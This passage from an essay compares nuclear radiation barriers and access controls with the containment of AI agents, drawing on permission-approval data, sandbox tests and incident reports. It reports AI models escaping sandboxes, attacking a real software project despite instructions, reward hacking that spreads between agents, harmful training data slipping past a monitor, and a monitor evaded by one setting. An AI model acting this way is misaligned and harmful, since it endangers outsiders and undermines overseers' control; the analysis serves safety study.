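Rolfe concludes that many tasks took about as long remotely as they would have by hand. That is generous, because the hourly rates for manual work are for one team and JET normally sent in two, which would have made manual work faster in all three cases. The remote inspection took twice as long but also produced a complete video record.

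Replacing the modules went well partly because their designers had intended a robot to do it. The gaps between tiles could be as small as 1.4 millimetres, and the handling tools locked together so that neighbouring modules could not collide. The staff had also spent much of the time on preparation, writing 390 detailed procedures and making more than 100 tools. In 1996, while people could still enter the vessel, the staff had installed 33 modules remotely as a trial.

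### Faults and surprises

Staff reported about seven equipment faults a week during the exchange, but only two of them delayed work by more than half an hour. In one, a wire to a camera arm's motor failed and left the arm sticking out, so the boom could not leave the vessel. The operators used Mascot, on the end of the same boom, to push the arm back into place. If that had failed, they might have had to send in a second manipulator through the opposite port. The exchange lost less than three days in total to equipment problems.

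Ten unplanned tasks came up. One bolt on a waveguide, a metal channel for radio waves, would not turn even at a force close to its breaking point, and the waveguide was trapping a divertor module. Staff spent three days making levers, a lamp and a viewing instrument. Using these, they found that a bent bracket was straining the bolt, and an operator levered the waveguide aside to free it. Dust had also covered two windows 1.75 metres below the divertor, and staff could reach them only through a slot 12 millimetres wide. The team built a vacuum nozzle 2.5 metres long and cleaned the windows in one shift.

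At JET, two new modules would not fit because they hit sheet-metal parts that workers had shaped by hand during earlier shutdowns. Staff had built their mock-up from survey measurements of the machine, but it did not show these clashes. Staff had to bring each module out and trim it.

Experience at JET supports keeping a skilled person in control, because a robot programmed only for the planned sequence would have had to stop at the first stuck waveguide. It is weaker evidence about machines with much higher radiation, since even in the worst case people could have entered the JET vessel again after about a year.

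JET later used remote handling for much larger jobs. *Design for High Productivity Remote Handling*, by Sykes, Collins and colleagues, describes the plan to give the machine an all-metal wall, which involved removing and installing 6,927 tiles and tile carriers. At that scale, speed became a design requirement. The remote handling system had been in routine use since 1998, and Nuclear Engineering International credits it with most of the refurbishment work.

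### Entries beneath the reactor vessel

Remote handling works when the people in charge know where the danger is and keep everyone out. American power plants had a series of accidents in a place where neither condition was certain to be met.

Many pressurised water reactors have a cavity beneath the reactor vessel. Thin tubes called thimbles run up through it into the core and carry small detectors that map the neutrons. The thimbles become intensely radioactive there, and workers pull them down into the cavity before refuelling. The cavity looks the same before and after, but according to a 1976 NRC circular, radiation in it appears to be low while the thimbles are in the core and can reach hundreds or possibly thousands of roentgens an hour once workers have withdrawn them.

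The NRC's *Information Notice No. 82-51* (1982) lists seven entries between 1972 and 1982 in which workers received 2.8 to 10 rem (28 to 100 millisieverts). Most had gone in to look for water leaks while colleagues were filling the refuelling pool above.

The last of the seven was at the Zion plant in Illinois, which had also had one in 1976. On 24 March 1982, workers finished withdrawing the thimbles at about four in the morning. Later that day, the water level in the pool began to fall. A shift foreman climbed down into the cavity to look for the leak and didn't check the radiation meter until the bottom of the ladder, where the reading was off the scale. The next day, after a repair, the shift engineer went in to check for further leakage and moved closer to the vessel. The engineer received about 5 rem, the present annual limit, during a visit of about 70 seconds.

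Several protections had failed before the engineer reached the ladder. Zion's procedures did not require a written work permit because a radiation technician would be present throughout. But the technician believed the radioactivity was spread evenly along the tubes, so gave no warning when the engineer moved towards the more radioactive end. The plant's radiation specialist and a foreman each assumed the other had explained the precautions. Nobody had told the engineer how long it was safe to stay, and the engineer's pocket dosimeter read only up to 0.2 rem.

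The shift engineer on duty also controlled the keys to the cavity, so the lock did little to restrain him or her. The NRC was particularly worried by the pattern this belonged to. In three of the four incidents after the 1976 circular, which listed the controls plants should adopt, the person who went in was a shift supervisor, the official responsible for applying those controls.

The NRC's *Information Notice No. 84-19* (1984) reports two more entries within 15 months, despite another warning. At Turkey Point in Florida, a technical adviser and a radiation technician went in without the special permit and with a meter that could not read above 5 roentgens an hour. The adviser received 1.3 rem in less than a minute. At the Robinson plant in South Carolina, an operator passed a "No Entry" sign and received about 0.5 rem in 30 seconds. The shift foreman had ordered the check for leaks without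 mentioning the radiation.

All these workers survived without reported injury, but at 2,000 roentgens an hour, the highest rate in several of the NRC's accounts, a worker would exceed today's annual limit in nine seconds. *Issue 97*, an assessment of the problem in the NRC's list of generic safety issues, notes that someone trapped in such a field for 15 minutes would receive 500 rem, a dose it treats as fatal. It put the chance of a death at one in 1,000 per incident, a figure it calls an educated guess.

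### Why maintenance can be more dangerous than operation

A running reactor emits far more radiation than one that has been shut down, but while it runs, the shield is closed and nobody has a reason to be inside. During maintenance, workers open the shield, move radioactive parts and drain water that served as shielding, often while colleagues work nearby. The hazard can change from one shift to the next, so a measurement from the day before may no longer be reliable.

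US Navy dose records are consistent with this. For 2010 to 2022, Holbert gives average annual doses of 10 millirem for fleet personnel and 17 millirem for personnel at the shipyards that maintain the ships. Both figures are very low, and averages don't show which jobs the doses came from.

Contractors may also change the hazard without the operators' knowledge. In February 1991, staff at the Hatch plant in Georgia were investigating a computer problem when a contractor operated the controls of a probe that travels in and out of the core. The NRC reports that this broke the plant's procedures and that the control room did not know about it. The agency saw a substantial potential for an overexposure.

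### Locks, permits and surveys

American rules define a very high radiation area as one where a person could receive 500 rads or more in an hour at one metre from the source. The NRC's *§ 20.1602 Control of access to very high radiation areas* requires plants to take additional measures to prevent accidental or unauthorised entry.

The rule doesn't prescribe a method, but the NRC's 2006 guide describes practices the agency accepts. Entrances stay locked except when somebody needs to go in. Each key opens only one area, and master keys are for emergencies. Every entry needs its own permit, because a general or standing permit could remain valid after conditions had changed. A radiation technician who can measure the current dose rate accompanies the worker to the entrance. Staff check at least once a week that the controls are in place.

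Several of these measures address specific failures in the cavity cases. Under the guide, before a job that will greatly increase radiation, such as withdrawing thimbles, plants should notify anyone who might authorise an entry. The supervisors for operations and radiation protection must also both know about an entry in advance, so that a shift supervisor cannot make the decision alone. An earlier proposal, described in *Issue 97*, went further and called for a single lock that would open only if two fairly senior managers agreed. The estimated cost to the owner was $2,500 per plant, mostly for paperwork. For AI, Mickens and colleagues similarly required five of seven administrators to approve any loosening of isolation.

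The guide says that no plant can absolutely prevent a determined person from getting in with wire cutters, and it recommends discipline for those who try. It also requires that people can always get out. Its list of past incidents includes one more notice about cavity entries, from December 1986, and none after that. This suggests that the controls eventually worked, although the list covers only events that the NRC chose to publicise.

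Locks and permits prevent large doses. For smaller ones, American plants have also had to keep exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", which can justify using a robot or an extra shield even when a worker's dose would stay within the limit. In July 2026 the NRC proposed removing this principle from its regulations, arguing that it is too subjective and leads to excessive caution at very low doses. Plants would instead follow set steps that become stricter as doses approach the limit. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as denying that the change would lower the standard of safety, and reports that the dose limits would stay the same. But the proposal would create a procedure that lets a worker exceed certain annual limits under set conditions, as long as the total over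 several years stays within bounds.

### Letting people in to examine AI systems

AI developers also have to let people behind their barriers. Engineers repair the sandboxes and monitoring software, contractors test models, and outside auditors check whether the safeguards work. They all need access that could do damage if misused.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose giving independent evaluators much the same access as employees, usually inside the developer's offices. They cite nuclear power as one of several industries that already use on-site inspection. Most outside evaluators have so far tested AI models through an external connection, from which they can learn little about how the developer runs and monitors the models internally.

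The first such assessment took place in March 2026. One staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses to monitor its own AI agents. The evaluator found that changing a single environment variable, a setting that programs read from outside their own code, caused the system to misclassify the agents' traffic, which made it much less likely to monitor them. METR considered the flaw very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

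A changed setting of this kind resembles the withdrawn thimbles because one action by an insider transforms the risk while everything looks normal. Such changes are also why testing a copy may not be enough. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers change their internal systems so often that outsiders would struggle to confirm that a copy was accurate. JET's engineers had the same trouble with sheet-metal parts, even though their machine changed far more slowly.

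The controls they suggest for evaluators overlap a good deal with the NRC's controls on entry:

| Control | Very high radiation area | Embedded assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Each key opens one area | Permissions no wider than those of staff who do similar work |
| Supervision | A radiation technician goes to the entrance | The developer supervises evaluators and may escort them |
| Records | The plant documents every entry and exit | The developer logs evaluators' activity |
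| Duration | Each entry has its own permit | The assessment is continuous, and the developer can revoke access quickly |

The last row shows two different responses to changing conditions. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment because models, tools and permissions change too fast for occasional visits, while the NRC's guide uses short, specific permits. Developers could combine the two by keeping evaluators on site permanently and giving them passwords and permissions that expire after each task.

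In a second assessment, at OpenAI in July and August 2026, the evaluators had too little access. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days on site investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped a sandbox. They could not question the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material to review that they had to hand a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Tight limits on evaluators can therefore leave faults undiscovered, much as a rule keeping everyone out of the reactor cavity would leave leaks unrepaired.

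### Whom the access limits protect

Remote handling keeps workers at a distance from a source of radiation, so its rules protect the people who follow them. Limits on access to an AI system mostly protect somebody else. They prevent the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and other secrets, and they protect outsiders from misuse of the model.

Distance protects workers from radiation, but it has nearly the opposite effect in AI evaluations. Charnock and colleagues expect on-site evaluators to be safer in one respect than remote ones, because remote access often involves sending credentials over the internet, where an attacker may steal them. An evaluator in the building can use a company computer in a secure room, and the company can check any notes before they leave. However, someone on site also overhears conversations and sees systems unrelated to the assessment.

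The shift engineer at Zion entered the reactor cavity despite the personal risk of a radiation dose. A careless contractor at an AI company risks losing a job but receives no dose, so AI developers should rely even less on self-interest to prevent mistakes. The contractor also has no dosimeter to show afterwards that something went wrong. Logs have to fill that role, and they help only if somebody reads them.

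An incident in April 2026 involved access of this kind. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, to a small group of partners that included Apple and Goldman Sachs. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) summarises press reports that a handful of people in a private online group began using the model on the day of its release. They belonged to a Discord community that looks for unreleased AI models. They reportedly used several methods, one of which relied on the access of a person who worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof.

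Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that environment or affected its own systems. The failure was in keeping people out, and nobody reported that the model had tried to escape.

The early reports don't establish how the contractor's access was limited or who was monitoring it, so they cannot show which control would have stopped the group. They do show that Anthropic's choice of partners was only part of the barrier, because the model was also available wherever a contractor needed it for work, and anyone who could borrow that contractor's access could use it too. At Hatch, a contractor moved a radioactive probe without the control room's knowledge. In both cases, the organisation responsible for the hazard depended on people it did not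 directly supervise. Jungco adds that AI companies commonly use contractors for work such as testing models, so a developer that reviews only its own employees' permissions will miss some of the people who can reach its most restricted systems.

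## Tests and usage data on AI sandboxes and permissions

Most of the people who decide what an AI agent can reach are ordinary users, and only a small minority are auditors or contractors. A coding agent typically asks before it takes a risky step, such as running a command, and the user approves or refuses, sometimes hundreds of times a day. An approval opens the barrier for one action, while a standing permission leaves it open. Records of both show how the barriers around agents change in everyday use.

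### How much protection an approval gives

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave a figure of 93 per cent. A high approval rate is weak evidence of careless review by itself, because most commands are harmless. If one request in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99 per cent of them. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but they may reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous.

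To test how well people review permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6 per cent of the time. Those who saw it early in a session refused about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for those who had already answered 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful.

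Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, in which a second AI model checks potentially risky actions before they run. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the commands. Willison agrees that this is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that the other 11 per cent would still have run.

Human review would have added little to the automatic check. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only six of those. If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16. Some commands apparently passed both checks because they looked harmless, which is a mild form of common-cause failure.

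The miss rate depends on the test. Anthropic reported in its earlier article that auto mode missed 17 per cent of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. The company warned that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, but its later experiment suggests that people seldom review requests that carefully.

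Anthropic also used a model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment, but the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

### From approving to interrupting

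People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers interactive Claude Code sessions by users who signed up after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20 per cent of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so over 40 per cent of the time.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for users with about 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop. Anthropic interprets the two trends as people switching from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

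The reasons for interrupting only partly support this reading. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and attributed 32 per cent to missing technical context or corrections and 17 per cent to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive. The five common reasons that Anthropic lists do not include danger, though some of the corrections may have prevented harm. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Those who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start, rather than coming to trust it through experience.

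Unlike an approval, which comes before the action, an interruption may come too late. This rarely matters in a typical turn, which lasts about 45 seconds. But the longest 0.1 per cent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before shortening somewhat. A user who comes back after half an hour can stop the agent but cannot recall an email it has sent. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, 0.8 per cent, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible.

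The same sample suggests that people supervise less on complex tasks, where supervision is harder. People appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

Whether oversight is getting weaker depends on how much protection manual approvals gave. If people refuse only about one dangerous command in seven, they lose little protection by giving up manual approvals, and the growth of automatic approval is less alarming than it looks. But neither study measured how many dangerous actions users stop by interrupting, which Anthropic would need to know before calling the new style of oversight better.

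### Permissions that accumulate

Many users also grant permissions that outlast the task. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that let it run certain shell commands without asking. About 5 per cent allowed any shell command. Another 43 per cent had rules that allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice gives the agent almost the same freedom. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks.

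These rules are penetrations in the barrier, and each probably saved a user an interruption. The figures count users who have at least one rule, so they don't show how many rules each user has or how often users delete them. But a rule that a user wrote for one afternoon's work keeps applying until somebody removes it, which goes against the principle of least privilege.

Anthropic says people choose such rules over a sandbox because a sandbox, though safe, takes a lot of maintenance. Someone has to configure it for each new capability, and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation. A user who is tired of permission requests can either do that work or write one broad rule.

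Auto mode suspends the broadest permission rules while it runs. They apply again when the user switches to another mode, so a person who checked the agent's behaviour only in auto mode would not see what they allow. Anthropic also concedes that its list of rules to suspend will inevitably be incomplete.

Figures on how many of an AI company's own agents run inside a sandbox are harder to find. Anthropic uses auto mode by default for all its internal work with Claude Code, which checks the agent's actions but does not isolate it. In one long internal session, the agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors. In another case, an employee asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to grant full administrative control of the account. Auto mode caught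 both, but the agents apparently had enough access to attempt these actions, so protection depended on the check.

Anthropic estimates that 80 per cent of actions by customers' agents came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. That category is too broad to show how many were in a sandbox.

### Controlled tests of models and safeguards

Usage data mostly describe agents doing ordinary work, which rarely puts a barrier under real strain. Researchers can learn more about how barriers perform under strain by changing the safeguards or the information the model receives.

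OpenAI investigated an incident in which its models gained internet access they were not supposed to have during cybersecurity tests run with reduced safeguards. A developer could repeat such tests with its normal safeguards on to see how much reducing them had raised the rate of unauthorised access.

That comparison would not show which safeguard made the difference if the whole setup changed at once. A ratio would not give the remaining risk either. If the models tried to compromise infrastructure in one run in ten under reduced safeguards, and normal safeguards cut that rate a hundredfold (like two tenth-value layers), they would still try in one run in a thousand, or 100 times in 100,000 runs. The factor might also differ for the next model, whereas a concrete wall attenuates neutrons of a given energy by the same factor whichever reactor they come from.

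In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real, unrelated software project. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute deliberately runs such tests in permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In its reasoning, the model described the project's maintainer as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI replayed the incident with different information to find out whether this mistake explained the attack.

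During long tasks, the software around an agent periodically replaces the history of its work with a summary, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet connection supplied the results of its actions, so nothing it did could reach a real person. In separate runs, they asked the model directly whether an attack would harm anyone.

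After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. The instruction had a large effect, but a barrier that fails 12 per cent of the time is slightly weaker than one tenth-value layer.

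Only the summary changed between replays, so they are good evidence that ignorance of the target's identity did not cause the attack. They also show that a model's answers can be a poor guide to its conduct, since six of the seven models often continued the attack in conditions where they said it would cause harm. This finding depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and conduct was clear in three models. All the replays started from one incident, so they cannot show how common such attacks are.

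### Eight models in simulated tests

To find out how often models attack outsiders, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each gave the model a permitted target and a summary of failed attempts to reach it. The researchers recorded whether the model tried to attack an outsider instead, and examined its written reasoning to see why it stopped when it did.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to complete an attack on an outsider | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
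|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
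| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Much of GPT-5.5's safety came from its surroundings and its own limits. It mostly stopped because of obstacles, so it might not score zero in an environment with fewer of them.

The low scores of the newer Claude models are also hard to interpret, because these models suspected much more often that the test was checking their alignment (whether they act as people intend). Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. The newer models may be better behaved or better at recognising a test, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell which. GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite problem, because in 89 per cent of runs its reasoning included statements that the results it was getting were fabricated. It might behave differently when the consequences are real.

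The rates should not be applied to real environments. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of AISI's 43 original runs (21 per cent). That is well below 60 per cent, but the two studies used different tasks and counted different things.

Even so, the simulations show that the July attack was not a one-off limited to one model. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Nuclear engineers design shields on much the same principle, since they can't rely on neutrons to stay contained without a barrier.

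### Cheating that spreads between agents

A barrier can hold while what it contains changes. Neutrons make steel radioactive, and agents can similarly leave work that changes how later agents behave.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade cheating and required agents to report any task they could not complete. When working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated by writing code to satisfy the faulty test.

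Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' work. An automatic check marked any program that passed the tests as accepted, even if it had cheated. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 34 per cent of the agents that saw it went on to cheat. Warnings from an honest agent worked best before the system had accepted anything. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the earlier cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82 per cent when it was marked as accepted.

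Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and every task was a programming problem with the same kind of fault. Models also differed greatly, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, whereas in deployed systems somebody has to cheat first. The experiments therefore show that cheating can spread in this way, but not how often it does in deployed systems.

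The effects of imitation and neutron capture differ in how long they last. A captured neutron changes the nucleus, so activated cobalt stays radioactive wherever workers move it, and only time reduces its activity. Vaid's models kept the same weights, and their cheating depended on what each agent had just read. When the record of the first problem contained an accepted cheat, the rate of cheating on the next problem in the same conversation rose from 32 to 70 per cent. The rate was 39 per cent when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so a restart removed most of the effect at once. However, a cheat left in a shared record does not decay with time, and it can influence new agents for as long as they read it.

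Imitation can also multiply, because each agent that copies a cheat gives others another example to copy. In this respect it is closer to a chain reaction than to activation, which stops with the parts that the neutrons reached because activated steel generally cannot activate other steel. In networks of 256 agents, the share that cheated on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but only to 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. The cheating did not continue indefinitely, and on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

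Finally, labels affect imitation, but they don't affect how many neutrons a steel bolt captures. After Vaid added one line to the record saying that an audit had overturned the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent.

### Training data that passes screening

Training is a closer parallel to activation because it changes the model's weights, and the change persists across sessions. This is partly why developers screen training data for harmful content.

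In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested at Anthropic whether a Claude model could produce harmful examples that would misalign a small research model without alerting a monitor. The monitor was much like the company's own production monitors. Claude was able to practise against it and succeeded after enough attempts.

The researchers describe this as a deliberately one-sided game. A real attacker might not have the monitor to practise on, screening is only one of several defences at Anthropic, and nobody deployed the resulting models. The experiment shows that data can pass this kind of screen and still do damage. It does not estimate how often that happens by accident.

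Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a less adversarial setting in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, an informal research update from Google DeepMind. The setting was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, often written by another model called the teacher. Removing the examples that displayed an unwanted trait often failed to remove the trait from the trained model. For two traits, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived scenario, they found small sets of questions where replacing the teacher's answers with another model's removed the trait, but dropping the questions did not.

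Activation control is more predictable than data filtering because a chemist can measure the cobalt in steel before it goes into a reactor. Engels and Nanda could not identify exactly which examples, or which features of them, carried the traits through the filter. Developers therefore need to test the trained model as well as its data, much as a radiation technician measures a part after it has been in the reactor rather than relying only on its specification.

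### A fixed sandbox around a changing model

More capable models put isolation to a harder test, so a sandbox whose code and settings never change can still become less protective.

The chance that a run ends in an escape is the chance that the model tries, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. If a model tries in 1 per cent of runs and succeeds in 1 per cent of its attempts, it escapes once in 10,000 runs. If its successor tries just as often but succeeds 20 per cent of the time, it escapes once in 500. Even if better training made the successor try only a tenth as often, it would escape once in 5,000 runs, twice as often as the old model.

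Mythos 5 attempted simulated attacks on outsiders more often than Opus 4.8 did, and the rate also rose from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that these increases may be partly because the earlier models ran into practical obstacles. The rate then fell in the Claude models that followed Mythos 5, so a developer cannot safely assume that the next model will behave like the last one.

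A developer also cannot rely on general checks before release. Anthropic admits that it saw no sign of misalignment this severe when it audited Mythos 5. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a misconfigured challenge that the model can solve only by breaking the rules.

Retesting after each change would measure how well a particular model, sandbox and set of permissions work together. If a developer installs a new model and a new web tool in the same week and the escape rate rises, testing only the new combination cannot show why. Testing the old model with the new tool, and the new model without it, would separate the effects of the two changes.

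Testers also need to measure escape attempts and successes separately. They can estimate how often a model tries to escape by giving it ordinary tasks in a realistic copy of its working environment. To measure the strength of the sandbox, they can tell the model to try to get out. This second test doesn't require hiding its purpose from the model, although the model might still hold back. The condition of a surveillance coupon in a fuel pool, by contrast, doesn't depend on whether it is part of a test.

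Testing a barrier also requires something for it to stop. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to attack coding agents with malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But with no permission checks, an average of only 0.09 per cent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode had almost nothing left to block. The test was like measuring a thick shield with a very weak neutron source. The result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is more informative, because an automatic review of the model's actions cut successful attacks from 19.03 per cent to 5.83 per cent, a factor of about three. OpenAI released a new version of that review soon afterwards, so the figure may be out of date.

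A change meant to strengthen a barrier can weaken it in places. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had got past auto mode. After Anthropic strengthened the check, Apollo tried a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. If Apollo had rerun only the attacks that had succeeded before, it would have found the improvement but none of the new gaps.

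Small changes in the rate of rare events take many runs to detect. A developer who wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing that the escape rate has doubled from 1 to 2 per cent needs about 2,300 runs of each version. Repeating that after every minor update would be expensive, so developers might reserve the full test for new models and major new tools, and use a shorter one for routine changes. They would also need to test when users' own settings change. In Anthropic's data, the share of users with standing permissions for shell commands grew by about a percentage point a week, and tests run only on new releases would have missed that growth.

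## Case reports of containment failures, 1974 and 2026

Unlike a test, an accident exposes a barrier to conditions that nobody chose, and investigators often find that somebody already knew about the weakness. Detailed records exist for a radiation leak on the Japanese nuclear ship *Mutsu* in 1974, an intrusion by OpenAI's models into another company's systems in July 2026, and three smaller incidents that Anthropic disclosed at the end of that month.

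### The *Mutsu*

The *Mutsu* was Japan's first nuclear-powered ship. According to the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute's *Nuclear Ship "MUTSU"* (1995), its reactor could produce about 36 megawatts of heat. The shield around the reactor had to protect the crew, who lived on board.

Nakao's *Radiation Leaks from Nuclear Power Ship "Mutsu"* describes the ship's first power trial. The Mutsu left its home port of Ohminato, in northern Japan, on 26 August 1974, and the crew started the reactor two days later, 800 kilometres out in the Pacific. At about 5 p.m. on 1 September, they raised the power to 1.4 per cent of full capacity, or about half a megawatt, and a radiation alarm went off. Fast neutrons were streaming through the shield, much as they do in the duct calculation.

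Nakao gives no dose rate for the leak. Mori, an official of the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum, calls it slight in the memoir *原子力船「むつ」の数奇な一生* ("The strange life of the nuclear ship *Mutsu*"). But a reactor's neutron output is proportional to its power, so the same gap would have let through about 70 times as many neutrons at full power. The crew found the fault early because they were raising the power gradually and had a working alarm.

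This was a design fault. The reactor had run for only four days at very low power when the alarm sounded, so neutrons had not had time to damage the shield. The *Mutsu* therefore illustrates the failure of a barrier that nobody had properly checked, rather than one that had aged.

Westinghouse, an American reactor manufacturer, had reviewed the shield design at the project's request and warned that neutrons might stream through it, but the designer changed nothing. Nakao puts this down partly to inexperience, since Japanese engineers had designed few reactor shields and misjudged shapes that were hard to calculate. One company built the hull and another the reactor, and nobody examined the shielding as a whole.

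Mori says that when the government's ship agency invited bids, Japanese shipyards were booming and none wanted a job that would tie up a berth during lengthy inspections. The forum where Mori worked therefore helped arrange separate contracts for the hull and the reactor, and Mori concedes that such compromises caused trouble later.

The project also lost the chance to test the shield near port. Workers had loaded the fuel in September 1972, and officials planned to run the reactor at low power at the mooring and in the bay. Local fishermen, who had just begun to succeed at scallop farming there, objected. After two years of negotiation, the trial took place on the open sea with reporters on board.

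The crew apparently had no plan for a leak. Sassa, in *Japan's Disastrous "Safety Myth"*, says they tried to plug it with borates mixed into the sticky rice for their evening meal, first throwing the mixture and then applying it by hand. Sassa was a police security chief in Tokyo at the time, so this account is second-hand. Sassa thinks lead plates would have been enough, but the rice was probably better against neutrons, since moist rice contains plenty of hydrogen and borates contain boron. The minister in charge had a direct telephone line to the captain, but it never rang, and the ministry learned of the leak from the television news.

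Radiation streamed out of the Mutsu's reactor until the crew shut it down, but many Japanese newspapers reported a leak of radioactivity, meaning that radioactive material had escaped. They were describing a failure of containment, when it was the shielding that had failed. The difference mattered a great deal to scallop sellers, who refused to let the ship return. A month later it was still drifting. *PROBLEM OF MUTSU* (1974), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, says the seamen's union was threatening to order its members off.

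Two scientists whom the fishermen trusted went aboard, measured the radiation throughout the ship and found nothing abnormal. Their result helped to end the dispute, although it tested the shield only if the reactor was running. The ship reached port on 15 October, just over six weeks after the alarm. Mori's figure of 50 days adrift matches the length of the whole voyage.

Engineers repaired the shield at Sasebo, in southern Japan, between 1978 and 1982. They built a new upper shield from concrete containing serpentinite, a rock that holds water in its crystals and so supplies hydrogen. They replaced the lead and polyethylene of the auxiliary shield with heavy concrete. They also added hydrogen-rich materials to the cap of the reactor vessel and the joint below it, and more shielding underneath the containment.

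The Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF) reports that sea trials began in 1990 and that the ship later sailed about 83,000 kilometres under nuclear power. The repair took about four of the 16 years between the leak and those trials. Mori blames politics for much of the delay.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

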